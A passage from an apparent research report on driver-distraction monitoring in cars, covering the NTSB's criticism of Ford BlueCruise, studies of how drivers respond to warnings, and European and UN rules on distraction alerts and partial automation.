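- The system should warn drivers about short distractions that add up over a prolonged period.
- It should distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object, such as a phone, in the driver's line of sight.
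- It should use more than one sense from the first alert onwards, and time its alerts to keep drivers' eyes off the road as briefly as possible.

The third change would end BlueCruise's silent first alert for drivers who are looking at the instrument panel. The silent alert has some logic because its message appears where they are already looking, but a driver who misses it can look away for eight seconds before hearing anything. At 75 mph, the car travels about 268 metres in that time.

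The agency also asked Ford to keep automatic braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to limit speeding more strictly. The recommendations to Ford cover new vehicles, so they would not help people who already own cars like the two that crashed.

Ford said that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would give the recommendations "serious consideration", according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. The investigators were objecting to the design, so a finding of no defects does not answer their criticism. The timer reset when it was supposed to, and the camera had the view that its designers had given it.

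In December 2026, Ford gave details of the system's second generation, which will first appear on an electric pickup called the Fathom. Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that the new version will drive from one motorway slip road to another, including through interchanges, while the driver supervises. Drivers have fewer reasons to stay involved when the car handles more of the journey, so monitoring them will matter more.

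NHTSA has been slow to act. The NTSB first asked it in 2020 to work with SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring. In July 2025, NHTSA said that SAE had shown little interest but that NHTSA had the expertise to write the standards alone, and it presented some early research that November. By the end of March 2026, it had made no progress towards a regulation. Since then, neither Ford nor NHTSA appears to have announced that it will adopt the three changes to monitoring.

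### The price of catching more distraction

Any system that detects more distraction will give more alerts. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers passed that milestone in autumn 2026. One extra alert per 100 miles would have meant 10 million extra alerts over that distance. Ford had reported three fatal crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA by the end of 2025. The NTSB thinks such crashes are underreported, but even so, almost all the extra alerts would have gone to drivers who were not about to crash.

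Some of those drivers would have been behaving well. Suppose a driver in busy traffic keeps alternating between one second checking the mirrors and side windows and 1.5 seconds looking ahead. If the system counts only the windscreen as the road, as BlueCruise does, the total time looking away reaches 10 seconds after 23.5 seconds, and the car gives an alert. If the same driver looks ahead for two seconds each time, the total keeps resetting and the car never gives an alert. Engineers could avoid many of these false alarms by treating a quick mirror check as part of driving, though the rule would be more complicated.

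Camera errors would also matter more under a strict two-second rule. Ford's timer resets after a single correct reading of the driver's eyes, but with the stricter rule, one wrong reading could interrupt a genuine look at the road and stop the total from clearing. Drivers whose glasses interfere with the camera might then get many more false alarms.

Even a justified alert could confuse a driver. Someone who has looked at the touchscreen for one second might hear a chime because of nine seconds of earlier glances they have forgotten. In Lees and Lee's experiment, drivers trusted unnecessary alarms when they could see the cause but distrusted alarms that seemed random. A message such as "Eyes off road for 10 of the last 20 seconds" would explain the alert, but it would also give the driver something else to read.

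These drawbacks are easier to justify at 75 mph, where BlueCruise might not brake for a stationary vehicle, than in a slow queue, where it is more likely to brake. Under the cost rule, a system could apply a stricter limit at high speed or in roadworks. BlueCruise did neither, and the NTSB criticises it for not adapting to the roadworks in Philadelphia.

### Alerting a driver who has been drinking

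If the system's reading three seconds after the alert reflects a response, the Philadelphia driver was able to respond despite the alcohol. A system that recognised the phone might therefore have led her to put it down. But an alert cannot reverse alcohol's effects on judgement and reaction time, and she would still have had five seconds or less to notice that the Elantra was stationary, choose between braking and swerving, and act.

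BlueCruise's monitoring system detects only distraction, so it could not detect that she was impaired. A separate Ford feature checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness and reduced alertness, so it is unavailable in hands-free driving, when an impaired driver might most easily go unnoticed.

Slowing the car would do more for such a driver than another chime, because it does not depend on the driver's reactions. BlueCruise can already do this, but only after the driver has ignored a series of alerts, and the system had classified this driver as watching the road. Stopping is also dangerous, since a car that halts in a motorway lane becomes the kind of obstacle involved in these crashes, which killed three people. Detecting the impairment before the journey starts would be safer.

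Since 2022, the NTSB has recommended that every new car be able to detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving. Congress had passed a law in 2021 requiring NHTSA to issue a rule on such technology by November 2024, but the agency missed the deadline. It had asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 18,000. As of March 2026, it planned to finish analysing them that November and had set no date for proposing a rule.

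## What owners' reports and vehicle data show about frequent warnings

Stricter monitoring helps only if drivers leave it on and don't drive worse because of it. Most of the evidence on both points comes from ordinary driving, where the driver steers and the car warns about a wandering gaze, a drift out of the lane or a vehicle ahead. Most of these warnings aren't takeover alerts, but they are common enough for researchers to study thousands of drivers on real roads instead of a few dozen in a simulator.

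### What Subaru owners reported

*Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) reports a September 2024 IIHS survey of 3,475 American owners. DriverFocus watches the driver's eyes and head through an infrared camera above the central screen. It also works during manual driving, while most camera systems in the United States work only during partial automation.

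When DriverFocus detects distraction, the car beeps three times and displays "keep eyes on road". The alert adapts a little to the situation, because it stays off while the driver is signalling or reversing and may come sooner if there is an obstacle ahead. Drowsiness alerts start with one beep and a suggestion to take a break, and can build up to beeping that continues until the driver opens their eyes.

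Most of the owners (87%) said they kept the system on for most or all drives. The default setting probably accounts for some of this, because DriverFocus usually switches back on whenever the car starts. Only drivers who have registered a profile can keep it off permanently, and 4% of them had done so.

Among the 3,246 owners who used the system at all, 97% had received a distraction alert in the previous 30 days and 37% a drowsiness alert. More than a quarter (28%) had received at least ten distraction alerts. Many owners thought these alerts were wrong:

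| How often drivers felt they were not distracted when alerted | Share of drivers |
|---|---|
| Every time | 12% |
| Most times | 31% |
| Sometimes | 37% |
| Rarely | 15% |
| Never | 5% |

Thus, 43% of drivers reported that most of their alerts were false alarms. But when asked what they had been doing at the time, 37% said they had been looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls. That takes the eyes off the road, which is what the system is designed to detect. Cox and colleagues conclude that misconceptions about distraction inflated the number of apparent false alarms.

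The most common answer, at 52%, was changing lanes. The system should not alert a driver who signals, so Cox and colleagues suspect that many had not signalled. A driver who checks the blind spot without signalling is still looking in the right place, and an alert about the road ahead does not correct the failure to signal. The clearest system errors involved 595 drivers who said they had rarely or never been looking away. Of these, 31% had been shifting in their seats and 13% touching their face or head, either of which can hide the eyes from the camera.

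In the survey, 9% of drivers recalled a time when they could have received an alert but didn't. Cox and colleagues take this as a low rate of misses, but it measures how many drivers remembered a missed alert, not how many lapses went without one. Someone too absorbed in a phone to notice the road is also unlikely to notice a missing alert.

Drowsiness alerts were rarer and often seemed wrong. Of the drivers who had received one, 81% said they had been alerted when they were not drowsy, and 12% said this had happened when they were about to fall asleep. As the earlier calculation showed, false alarms are expected to be common when the condition being detected is rare. In a large naturalistic study that Cox and colleagues cite, drivers were visibly drowsy in less than 2% of the sampled driving and visibly distracted in nearly 52%.

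Owners were still fairly positive. Of those who used the system, 64% said it encouraged them to drive more safely, 43% said they looked away from the road less, and 19% believed an alert had helped them avoid a crash. However, a driver who brakes after a beep can't know whether they would have braked anyway.

The sample probably makes the system look more acceptable than it is. Subaru emailed 200,000 owners, and only 1.7% completed the survey. Of those, 69% were over 60, and older people tend to drive distracted less often, so they would trigger fewer alerts. The answers also depend on owners' memories of a month of alerts.

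### Who switches warnings off

Cox and colleagues asked drivers who had turned DriverFocus off in their profile to explain why, and 133 did. They could give more than one reason:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Too many alerts | 41% |
| Annoying | 40% |
| Distracting | 21% |
| Works badly with glasses | 9% |
| Privacy | 8% |
| No need for it | 8% |

These are small numbers (41% is about 55 people), but a larger comparison shows a similar pattern. Among owners who used the system sometimes or less often, 67% found the alerts annoying and 57% found them distracting, compared with 41% and 25% of regular users.

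Cox and colleagues suggest that the people who switch the system off could benefit from it most, since frequent alerts may mean that they are often distracted. This is probably true of some of them, but a driver whose glasses confuse the camera may also get many alerts and gain nothing from them. The researchers had no recordings to distinguish between these two kinds of driver.

Inspecting cars avoids relying on owners' memories. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) describes a check of nearly 2,400 cars brought in for servicing around Washington, DC. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025) report in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* that the systems they checked keep their last setting when the car restarts. Those settings are therefore a better guide to drivers' lasting choices than the settings of a system that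 switches itself back on.

| System | Cars with it switched on |
|---|---|
| Forward collision warning or automatic braking | 96% |
| Lane departure warning or prevention | 87% |
| Visual speed warning | 71% |
| Audible speed warning | 14% |

Eight years earlier, drivers had left lane systems on in only 51% of cars. Since then, manufacturers have replaced many of the beeps with vibrations in the seat or steering wheel, and most systems now also help steer. In the newer study, drivers were substantially less likely to leave the systems on in cars from the two manufacturers that still used visual and audible lane alerts.

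Drivers' preferences explain only part of these figures. Many manufacturers have moved the switch for lane alerts from a button to a settings menu, so the 87% may include people who dislike the alerts but have never found the setting. The low figure for audible speed warnings may partly reflect factory settings, because IIHS recommends that manufacturers deliver cars with speed warnings enabled.

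Cox and colleagues propose an adaptive compromise in which the car would vibrate at the first sign of distraction or slight drowsiness, and would use sound only after repeated lapses or if the driver seemed to be asleep. This would spare most drivers the sound, but the people who now switch the system off would still hear it most often.

### Do warnings encourage riskier driving?

A driver who keeps a warning on may still drive less carefully because of it. This tendency to take more risks when we feel safer is called risk compensation. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) cites research from as early as 1975 that found it reduced the benefits of seat belts, and later work with similar results for airbags and antilock brakes.

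Yang, Agarwal and Konana (2025), in *General Behavioral Impact of Smart System Warnings*, studied data transmitted by 195,743 cars from one large manufacturer. Some cars had blind-spot detection, which shows a light when a vehicle is approaching alongside. Others had forward collision and lane departure warnings, which buyers nearly always got as a pair, and the rest had none of the three.

New Atlas' *Your car’s 'safety' bleeps may actually degrade safe driving* explains the two measures of risky driving. Hard braking meant losing more than 6 mph of speed per second. Speeding meant driving more than one standard deviation above the average speed on the same stretch of road, so a car could count as speeding while below the legal limit. Compared with cars that had no warnings, the daily number of events differed as follows:

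| Warnings fitted | Speeding | Hard braking | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot | 9.34% fewer | 6.76% fewer | 19% fewer |
| Forward collision and lane departure | 5.34% more | 5.65% more | 15% fewer |

People who pay for safety features may already drive differently from people who don't. Texas McCombs' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire* reports that the team controlled for the cars' other features and for driver demographics such as age, sex and income. These controls cannot remove differences that nobody measured, such as a taste for driving fast. A long commute could also matter, because it gives a driver more chances to brake hard.

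With each additional month, drivers with blind-spot detection sped 0.40% less often and drivers with lane departure warnings sped 0.32% more often, or about 5% less and 4% more over a year. This change over time is some evidence that the warnings themselves had an effect, because differences in who bought the cars would less easily explain why the groups kept diverging.

The increase in hard braking is weaker evidence of recklessness than the increase in speeding. Forward collision warnings prompt drivers to brake, so some of the additional hard braking may be a response to the warnings, but that would not explain the speeding.

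### Reflex against reflection

Yang and colleagues explain the opposite results with a theory of two kinds of thinking. An urgent warning triggers System 1, which is fast and automatic. The driver swerves back or brakes, learns little from it and comes to feel that the car will always step in. A blind-spot light requires no immediate action, which leaves time for System 2, which is slower and deliberate. The driver can reflect on having nearly missed a car and look more carefully next time.

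The team tested the theory by comparing men with women. Earlier research led them to expect women to be slower to take more risks after urgent warnings and quicker to learn from informative ones, and the data matched both predictions. But this pattern would also appear if women were simply more cautious with any new technology, whatever kind of thinking it triggered.

The larger problem is that the study compared only two sets of warnings, which differ in more than urgency. One uses a silent light to warn about the next lane, and the other usually makes a noise to warn about the driver's own lane. A blind-spot light might also reduce speeding without making drivers reflect. Drivers who want to go faster than the traffic have to keep changing lanes, and a light that often shows the next lane is occupied may keep them in their lane.

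A smaller experiment suggests that people can learn from urgent warnings. Navarro, Reynaud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers’ Visual and Driving Behaviors*, had 38 people drive a simulator for about six hours over six weeks. Half had a collision warning that sounded whenever they were within 3.5 seconds of hitting the car in front. They averaged 2.5 near-collisions, compared with 7.05 for drivers without the warning. Outside these events, the drivers with warnings kept a larger safety margin, possibly to avoid setting off the alarm.

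That is the opposite of risk compensation. However, the warning in the simulator was perfectly accurate, and participants knew researchers were watching. A driver who hears false alarms in everyday driving might be less inclined to keep extra distance in response to the system. Navarro and colleagues also note that earlier studies had mixed results, with some drivers following more closely when they had a warning and others staying farther back.

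Agarwal suggests that a car could repeat a lane departure warning after the event, when the driver has time to think about it. This would be inexpensive to try and would test the theory directly. If drivers who got the delayed message improved while those who got only the urgent one did not, that result would be much better evidence for the theory than a comparison of two different safety features.

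### How much of the benefit drivers use up

Even if the extra speeding and braking are real, the warnings appear to prevent more crashes than they cause. Yang and colleagues estimate that hard braking reduced the safety benefit of the forward collision and lane departure warnings by 1.71%, and that speeding reduced it by 1.66%. If these are percentage points of the collision rate, the cars would have had about 17 to 18% fewer collisions without the change in behaviour, instead of 15%. The exact figure depends on how much the two effects overlap, since fast drivers often have to brake hard. The change in behaviour would then have cancelled between a tenth and a fifth of the benefit.

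Maheshri and colleagues reached a similar overall result using a method that better accounted for differences between buyers. They combined records of every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 with police crash reports. Manufacturers often introduced driver assistance on the expensive version of a model first, so the researchers could compare versions of the same model before and after it was added. Acura, for example, added it to the top version of the MDX in 2015 and the middle version in 2018, but not to the cheapest version during the study.

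This method works if the same sorts of people bought the top version before and after it gained the technology. The researchers found that buyers' income, age and household size hardly changed. Drivers who switched to equipped cars early and those who switched late also had similar crash rates before switching.

Driver assistance reduced single-vehicle crashes by 14% and multi-vehicle crashes by 11%. Fatal single-vehicle crashes fell by about a third. The estimated effect on fatal multi-vehicle crashes was close to zero but very uncertain, ranging from a 22% fall to a 28% rise.

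These figures come from crashes on real roads, so they already include the effect of any riskier driving. They show that risk compensation did not cancel the benefit, but they don't show how much risk compensation there was. They also cover packages that could brake or control the car's speed as well as warn the driver, so Maheshri and colleagues cannot say what the warnings alone would have achieved.

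### Mazda's attention alert

The Highway Loss Data Institute, the sister organisation of IIHS, used insurance claims to compare Mazdas that had different packages of safety features with Mazdas that had none. One package differed from the next mainly by adding Driver Attention Alert, which tells a tired or inattentive driver to take a rest, so comparing the two offers a way to isolate that alert's effect.

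HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) gives these reductions in the frequency of claims:

| Package | Damage to other people's property | Damage to the driver's own car |
|---|---|---|
| Without Driver Attention Alert | 30% | 16% |
| With Driver Attention Alert | 23% | 13% |

IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) calls this a notable exception because the benefits generally grew with each added feature. The likely reason it gives is that the alert may sound too rarely to affect the figures, since it becomes active only after about 20 minutes of driving between 41 and 86 mph and may not work where lane markings are unclear.

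Insurance claims are also a poor measure of the alert's effect, because most are for low-speed bumps in car parks and the alert is silent below 41 mph. By contrast, adding automatic braking in reverse brought the reduction in property damage claims to 39%.

The smaller reductions in the table do not mean that the alert did harm. The package with the alert accounted for only 5% of the insured time in the study, and few recent Mazdas lacked every feature, which made comparisons less certain. The result also provides little evidence about cameras that track the eyes, because Mazda's system infers inattention from a road-facing camera and other information from the car and cannot directly detect a driver looking at a phone.

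The same data suggest that blind-spot alerts work, though perhaps less well than the 19% in the telematics study implies. Cars with both these alerts and a warning for traffic crossing behind a reversing car had 4 to 13% fewer claims, depending on the type of insurance.

### Where drivers look when the car beeps

Twenty-eight percent of the Subaru owners agreed that the alerts were distracting. Researchers have to track drivers' eyes to find out whether an alert actually takes attention from the road, and few have done so. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, notes that most research on safety features is about crashes, not where drivers look.

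The most direct evidence comes from *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, the simulator study in which most drivers lifted their foot after a false warning. In another part of the study, half of the 32 participants got a warning on the instrument display 250 metres before a broken-down car hidden by a bend. The warned drivers looked away from the road for a median of 1.49 seconds, compared with 0.40 seconds for the others. They spent almost all of that time looking at the display showing the warning.

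A car at 100 km/h travels about 30 metres in the extra 1.1 seconds. In this case the extra time did not detectably slow drivers' reactions, probably because they had time to spare. The stationary car came into view 44 metres away, more than seven seconds after the warning if the driver kept to 100 km/h. A typical forward collision warning comes about 2.3 seconds before impact, so a driver who spent 1.1 seconds reading a message would lose almost half the available time.

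But urgent warnings don't necessarily have this effect. The 2021 review cites data from real driving in which collision warnings made drivers who were looking elsewhere redirect their gaze, presumably to see what was happening on the road. In the six-week simulator experiment, drivers with warnings also moved their eyes up and down less during near-collisions and looked at fewer places. Drivers can keep watching the road when they hear a plain sound, but a changing text message gives them a reason to look at the dashboard.

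An alert may also occupy the driver's attention. Navarro and colleagues found that drivers with the collision warning took significantly longer to brake during near-collisions than drivers without it, and they suggest that the mental effort of processing the warning slowed them down. Another possible explanation is that the warning group, which had far fewer near-collisions, had different kinds of them, such as slow approaches in which the driver saw no need to hurry.

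Drivers can also come to rely on alerts, which may leave them less aware when none sounds. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* describes an experiment with 40 people in which earlier warnings reduced drivers' situation awareness during normal events that came without a warning.

### What applies to automated cars

The findings on annoyance apply best to partially automated cars, because attention reminders in those cars use similar cameras and can make the same mistakes when a driver has sunglasses on or a hand on the face. The consequences differ, though, because a Subaru owner who turns DriverFocus off keeps driving as before, while a driver who resents reminders during partial automation may stop using the automation or learn to satisfy the sensor, as many of the Tesla drivers did within a month.

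The crash reductions come from cars that warn or brake for someone who is already driving, so the 15% reduction from collision and lane warnings can't be used to estimate how many crashes a better takeover request would prevent. IIHS (2024) reported that crash records and insurance data offer little evidence that partial automation prevents collisions, and its president compared the technology to heated seats.

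Risk compensation probably applies, but it would more likely take the form of looking away than speeding, because a driver who feels protected has less opportunity to speed when the car controls its own speed and more opportunity to look away. The theory of reflex and reflection gives no clear prediction for attention reminders. Like a lane departure warning, a reminder requires an immediate response, but the driver only has to look at the road and has time afterwards to think about why the reminder came.

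Under conditional automation, a takeover request can hardly distract a driver who is already reading instead of watching the road. It can still draw their eyes to the dashboard first, which is a reason to keep the message short or use a head-up display. Under partial automation, designers have to weigh the second or so that a reminder draws the driver's eyes off the road against the lapses in attention it interrupts. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* cites a study in which drivers who were supposed to be supervising the car but got no reminders looked away for up to 40 seconds at a time.

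## Europe's mandatory distraction warning and the rules around it

Since 7 July 2026, every new car, van, lorry and bus in the European Union has needed a system that warns drivers who look away from the road for too long. New models had needed one since July 2024. The system mainly protects people driving manually. Carmakers may let it switch off while partial or conditional automation is running, as long as the automation has its own suitable driver monitoring. Separate United Nations rules cover driving with these kinds of automation.

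The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) cites an estimate that distraction causes 10 to 30% of crashes in Europe. The Commission still kept the requirements modest because drivers and seating positions vary widely and the technology was immature, so the rule covers only long looks away from the road. It does not prescribe a type of sensor, but *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026) describes in-cabin cameras and sensors as critical for meeting it.

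### Which looks count

The technical details are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023). They divide the driver's view into three areas, measured from a standard eye position above the seat:

- Area 1 covers the roof and the parts of the cabin more than 55° to the left or right.
- Area 2 covers the windscreen and windows, plus a margin of 10° around them.
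- Area 3 covers whatever remains below a plane that slopes down at 30° from the driver's eyes.

The system has to warn drivers only when they look into Area 3, although a carmaker may extend that area into the other two. An object 70 centimetres in front of the driver's eyes has to be at least about 40 centimetres below eye level to fall within Area 3. A phone in the lap is easily low enough, but one at the top of the steering wheel, where the Philadelphia driver apparently held hers, probably is not, and a touchscreen mounted high on the dashboard may not be either.

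Before the Commission adopted the rule, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected in a letter about a draft that the area covered little more than the laps and feet of the people in the front seats (ETSC, 2023). The final test includes the instrument panel and the infotainment screen, but only where they lie within Area 3. The rule still does not require a warning when drivers turn round to look at the back seat, which was another of ETSC's concerns.

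### Six seconds in town and three and a half on faster roads

At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who has looked into Area 3 for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. Carmakers can add up to 1.5 seconds in conditions they have declared difficult for the system.

If a driver looks down at a phone while travelling at 30 km/h on a residential street, the car may travel 50 metres before it has to give a warning. At 100 km/h, the warning must come sooner, but the car will already have travelled 97 metres.

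| Speed | Time limit | Distance covered | Distance in difficult conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6 s | 50 m | 63 m |
| 49 km/h | 6 s | 82 m | 102 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 49 m | 69 m |
| 100 km/h | 3.5 s | 97 m | 139 m |

The change in the time limit at 50 km/h is awkward because that is a common speed limit in European towns. A driver going just under 50 km/h can travel 33 metres farther without a warning than one going exactly 50. ETSC called the longer limit incomprehensible, since towns have more pedestrians and cyclists, and cited research linking glances away from the road of more than two seconds to a doubled risk of collision. A crash at 30 km/h usually does less harm than one at 100, so the cost rule gives some support to a later warning at low speed, but much less if the car is approaching a pedestrian.

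The car counts the time from the start of the look, whatever its speed. If a driver looks down for four seconds at 45 km/h and then reaches 50 km/h without looking up, the warning is due immediately.

The rule is weakest on repeated short looks away from the road. A blink or a camera error must not restart the count of how long the driver has looked away, but the carmaker decides how long a look back at the road must last to restart it. The rule sets only a minimum tolerance of 50 milliseconds. A driver could therefore look at a phone for three seconds, look up for half a second and repeat this for miles without the law requiring a warning.

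Europe's rules would not require a warning for short looks like the San Antonio driver's during manual driving either. A preliminary report for the European Commission had identified a measure that would detect them, based on more than two seconds of looking away within any six. Euro NCAP also covers such looks by counting a total of 10 seconds of looking away within 30, but it awards safety ratings and cannot stop a carmaker from selling a car. The Commission intends to adopt requirements on intermittent distraction, mental distraction and looking to the rear by July 2027.

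### How the car warns, and how officials test it

The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. It may grow stronger until the driver looks up. Most of the sound should fall between 50 and 90 decibels, and the carmaker may adjust the volume to cabin noise.

Drivers can switch off the warnings or the whole system, depending on what the carmaker offers, but whatever they switch off must come back on the next time they start the car. This is stricter than in the American Subarus, where drivers with a registered profile could keep the system off permanently. People who dislike the alerts can still avoid them with a few taps at the start of every journey.

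The European Commission requires carmakers to design the system to "minimise the system error rate" in real driving, but sets no maximum rate. The official test does not measure false alarms, so a system could pass even if it also beeped at drivers who were watching the road. In the test, a driver looks at up to 14 places, such as the left knee, the gear shifter and the infotainment screen, once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h. The testers record whether a warning comes in time.

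A system can also miss a look and still pass. The testers try the same place up to twice more, and the system fails only if it misses every time. If a system randomly missed one long look in five, the chance of three misses in a row would be 0.2³, or 0.8%, so it would pass all 28 combinations of place and speed about 80% of the time. Misses in a real car are probably less random, because a camera that cannot see a driver's eyes in one position will keep failing there, and the test is better at catching that sort of fault.

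By default, the driver in the official test has no glasses, hat, mask or beard, so the test leaves out some of the conditions most likely to cause errors. Some Subaru owners, for example, gave glasses as their reason for switching the alerts off. Carmakers must also submit evidence from their own tests that the system works for a representative part of the population.

### Early reactions to the mandate

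Within two weeks of the deadline, n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026) reported that the beeping irritated testers but that even data protection advocates were satisfied.

The public was more concerned about privacy. Carscoops ran the headline *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* (2026), and *Datenschützer geben Entwarnung bei Kameras im Auto* (Knauth, 2026) describes sharp criticism on German social media under the slogan "Big Brother rides along". German data protection officials saw no general breach of the law and pointed out that state authorities can check whether carmakers comply and take enforcement action over serious violations.

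The rule gives drivers some privacy protection. The warning system must operate as a closed loop, must not identify the driver by face or any other biometric data, and may record and keep only the data it needs to work. These limits apply only to the distraction warning. The same camera could also serve other features, such as recognising a driver to adjust the seat, and general data protection law would govern those.

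There is no good evidence yet on whether the warnings reduce crashes, and five months is too short for crash records to show it. Michael Praxenthaler, a traffic psychologist at the insurer Allianz's technology centre, told the German press agency that field studies show such systems can improve where drivers look, but that nobody has yet demonstrated a lower crash risk in real traffic.

New models needed the warning two years before existing ones did, so researchers could compare cars of the same age with and without it. They would have to allow for other differences, because newly designed cars probably also have better brakes and sensors. They would also need to know how often owners switch the warning off.

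### When the car is steering: Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers partial automation. It comes from UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, whose vehicle regulations also apply in many countries outside the EU. The original version of the regulation requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and the direction of their eyes or head. Looking at the instrument panel counts as looking away.

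If the driver looks away and ignores every warning, the slowest sequence the regulation allows above 10 km/h is:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 s | Make the request stronger, with sound or vibration |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take control immediately |
| 18 s | Begin its response to an unavailable driver, which ends in a complete stop |

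At 100 km/h, the car would travel 500 metres in those 18 seconds before it began to respond by itself. A carmaker can design the system to act sooner, skip steps or start with a stronger warning.

The first request must combine a visual message with sound or vibration unless the car can confirm that the driver has seen the message. This largely matches the NTSB's recommendation to alert drivers through more than one sense from the start. The exception might still permit a silent message like BlueCruise's for a driver looking at the instrument panel, if the carmaker could show that the driver had noticed it.

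A separate sequence of warnings applies when the driver lets go of the wheel. The car must give the first warning to hold the wheel again within five seconds, or within ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. It must add sound or vibration within another ten seconds.

A look at the road must last at least 0.2 seconds to count, the same time that reset BlueCruise's timer. But UNECE also requires carmakers to deal with repeated short looks away, for example by demanding a longer look at the road or by giving the next request immediately. The San Antonio driver needed such a measure, but the regulation gives no numbers for it, so much depends on what each carmaker proposes and what the approval authority accepts.

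The rules require only a mild lockout. The car must bar a persistently inattentive driver from using the automation at least when it has started its response to an unavailable driver more than once, and the ban ends the next time the driver starts the car. Tesla's 2020 system locked drivers out sooner, after a single unanswered warning sequence.

The regulation is changing quickly. *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), from the vehicle-rules tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, reports that a second series of amendments was adopted in June 2026. During the earlier debate, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but feared that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car would bring partial automation too close to automated driving. Another proposal from April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let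 cars on motorway-like roads go without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel at speeds up to 130 km/h.

If drivers no longer have to hold the wheel, monitoring their eyes becomes more important. UNECE concedes that these systems cannot directly assess whether a driver is thinking about the road. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, some drivers hit an obstacle while looking at it, and they would have passed the regulation's checks on both hands and eyes.

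### When the driver may look away: Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a form of conditional automation for motorways and similar roads. It originally limited the cars to 60 km/h, but later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. Drivers may look away but must remain able to respond. The car monitors them for signs that they can, such as blinking or deliberate movements, and warns them if they seem unavailable. If the driver does not react, the car must issue a takeover request within 15 seconds.

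The takeover request must become stronger within four seconds. If the driver does not take over, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights flashing. It normally has to wait at least ten seconds after the request before slowing, except when there is a serious fault. The car must handle an imminent collision itself.

The ten-second minimum is slightly longer than the 9.5 seconds that Liang's rule would give a slow driver, and far longer than the four-second default that Mostafavi and colleagues took from the regulation. An adaptive system that followed the regulation could give slow drivers more than ten seconds, but it could not begin stopping the car after seven, even if the driver was usually quick.

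When a handover is known in advance, the car must request it early enough to stop before the handover point if the driver does not respond. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. It then needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which the regulation treats as the normal maximum for this manoeuvre. The car would therefore have to make the request at least 524 metres before the end of the stretch where it can drive itself.

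This resembles Liang's advice for planned handovers, except that the distance depends on what the car needs to stop safely, not on the individual driver. It protects even a driver who has fallen asleep, which no prediction of takeover time can do, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is still a hazard.

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted a framework for automated driving that extends UN rules beyond lane keeping. According to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026), the framework includes common safety requirements and monitoring after the cars go on sale.

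### The United States and China

The distraction warning is also spreading outside Europe. In March 2026, the same UN forum adopted Regulation 183, which is based on the EU rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025). Neither the United States nor China belongs to the agreement under which countries apply these regulations.

The United States has no equivalent requirement, although Carscoops announced in a headline that America would be next. NHTSA has made little visible progress on the driver monitoring standards that the NTSB asked for. American regulators have instead dealt with weak monitoring after the cars were on the road, as they did with Tesla's recall.

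China's regulator has also used a recall to get camera monitoring into Teslas. Regulation 171 likewise requires cars to monitor the driver's eyes and hands, but carmakers must comply before they sell the car.

### Room for adaptive alerts

The EU rule expressly lets a warning depend on "previous events, driver's behaviour, road conditions, weather" and other relevant information. Its time limits are maximums, so a car could warn a driver after two seconds if they had already looked down five times in the past minute. It could also use a louder sound for a driver who kept returning to a phone, or use vibration before sound, the compromise from Cox and colleagues, because a message and a vibration together satisfy the rule.

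The rules leave much less room to make warnings more lenient. A car cannot wait eight seconds to warn a driver, however good their record. Tesla also could not bring Musk's idea of letting drivers text in light traffic to Europe under the original Regulation 171, because the car must respond to five continuous seconds of looking away regardless of traffic.

Regulation 171 permits adaptive alerts and, in two cases, requires a simple form of them. It requires a different response when short looks are repeated and when the driver repeatedly fails to respond. The distraction rule for manual driving requires nothing similar.

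Two other features of the EU rule make individual adaptation harder. The rule bans identifying drivers, so the warning system cannot recognise who has sat down and load that person's history. The carmaker must also be able to show that it needs any data the system keeps. Within those limits, the system could still learn during a journey and perhaps use a profile that the driver had selected. If a couple shared a car and never selected a profile, the system would learn from a mixture of their habits.

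The official test also gives carmakers no credit for systems that adapt well. The system must judge the driver attentive for at least a minute before the test starts and for at least 15 seconds before each look. These pauses make the results easier to compare, but testers never see how the system handles a driver who has just responded to a warning and gone straight back to the phone.

### Uniform or individual warnings

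Uniform warnings are easier to learn, and people who rent, borrow or buy a different car should not have to work out what each beep means. UNECE notes that a common standard for messages and controls would help drivers use different manufacturers' systems safely. Familiar timing also makes a warning seem less arbitrary. Drivers who never expect extra help cannot be disappointed when it fails to arrive, as the drivers in Reinmüller's study were.

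A fixed limit is also easier to enforce. Testers can check 3.5 seconds with a stopwatch, and after a crash, investigators can work out when the warning should have come. If the limit depended on months of one driver's behaviour, they would need that history and the software that interpreted it.

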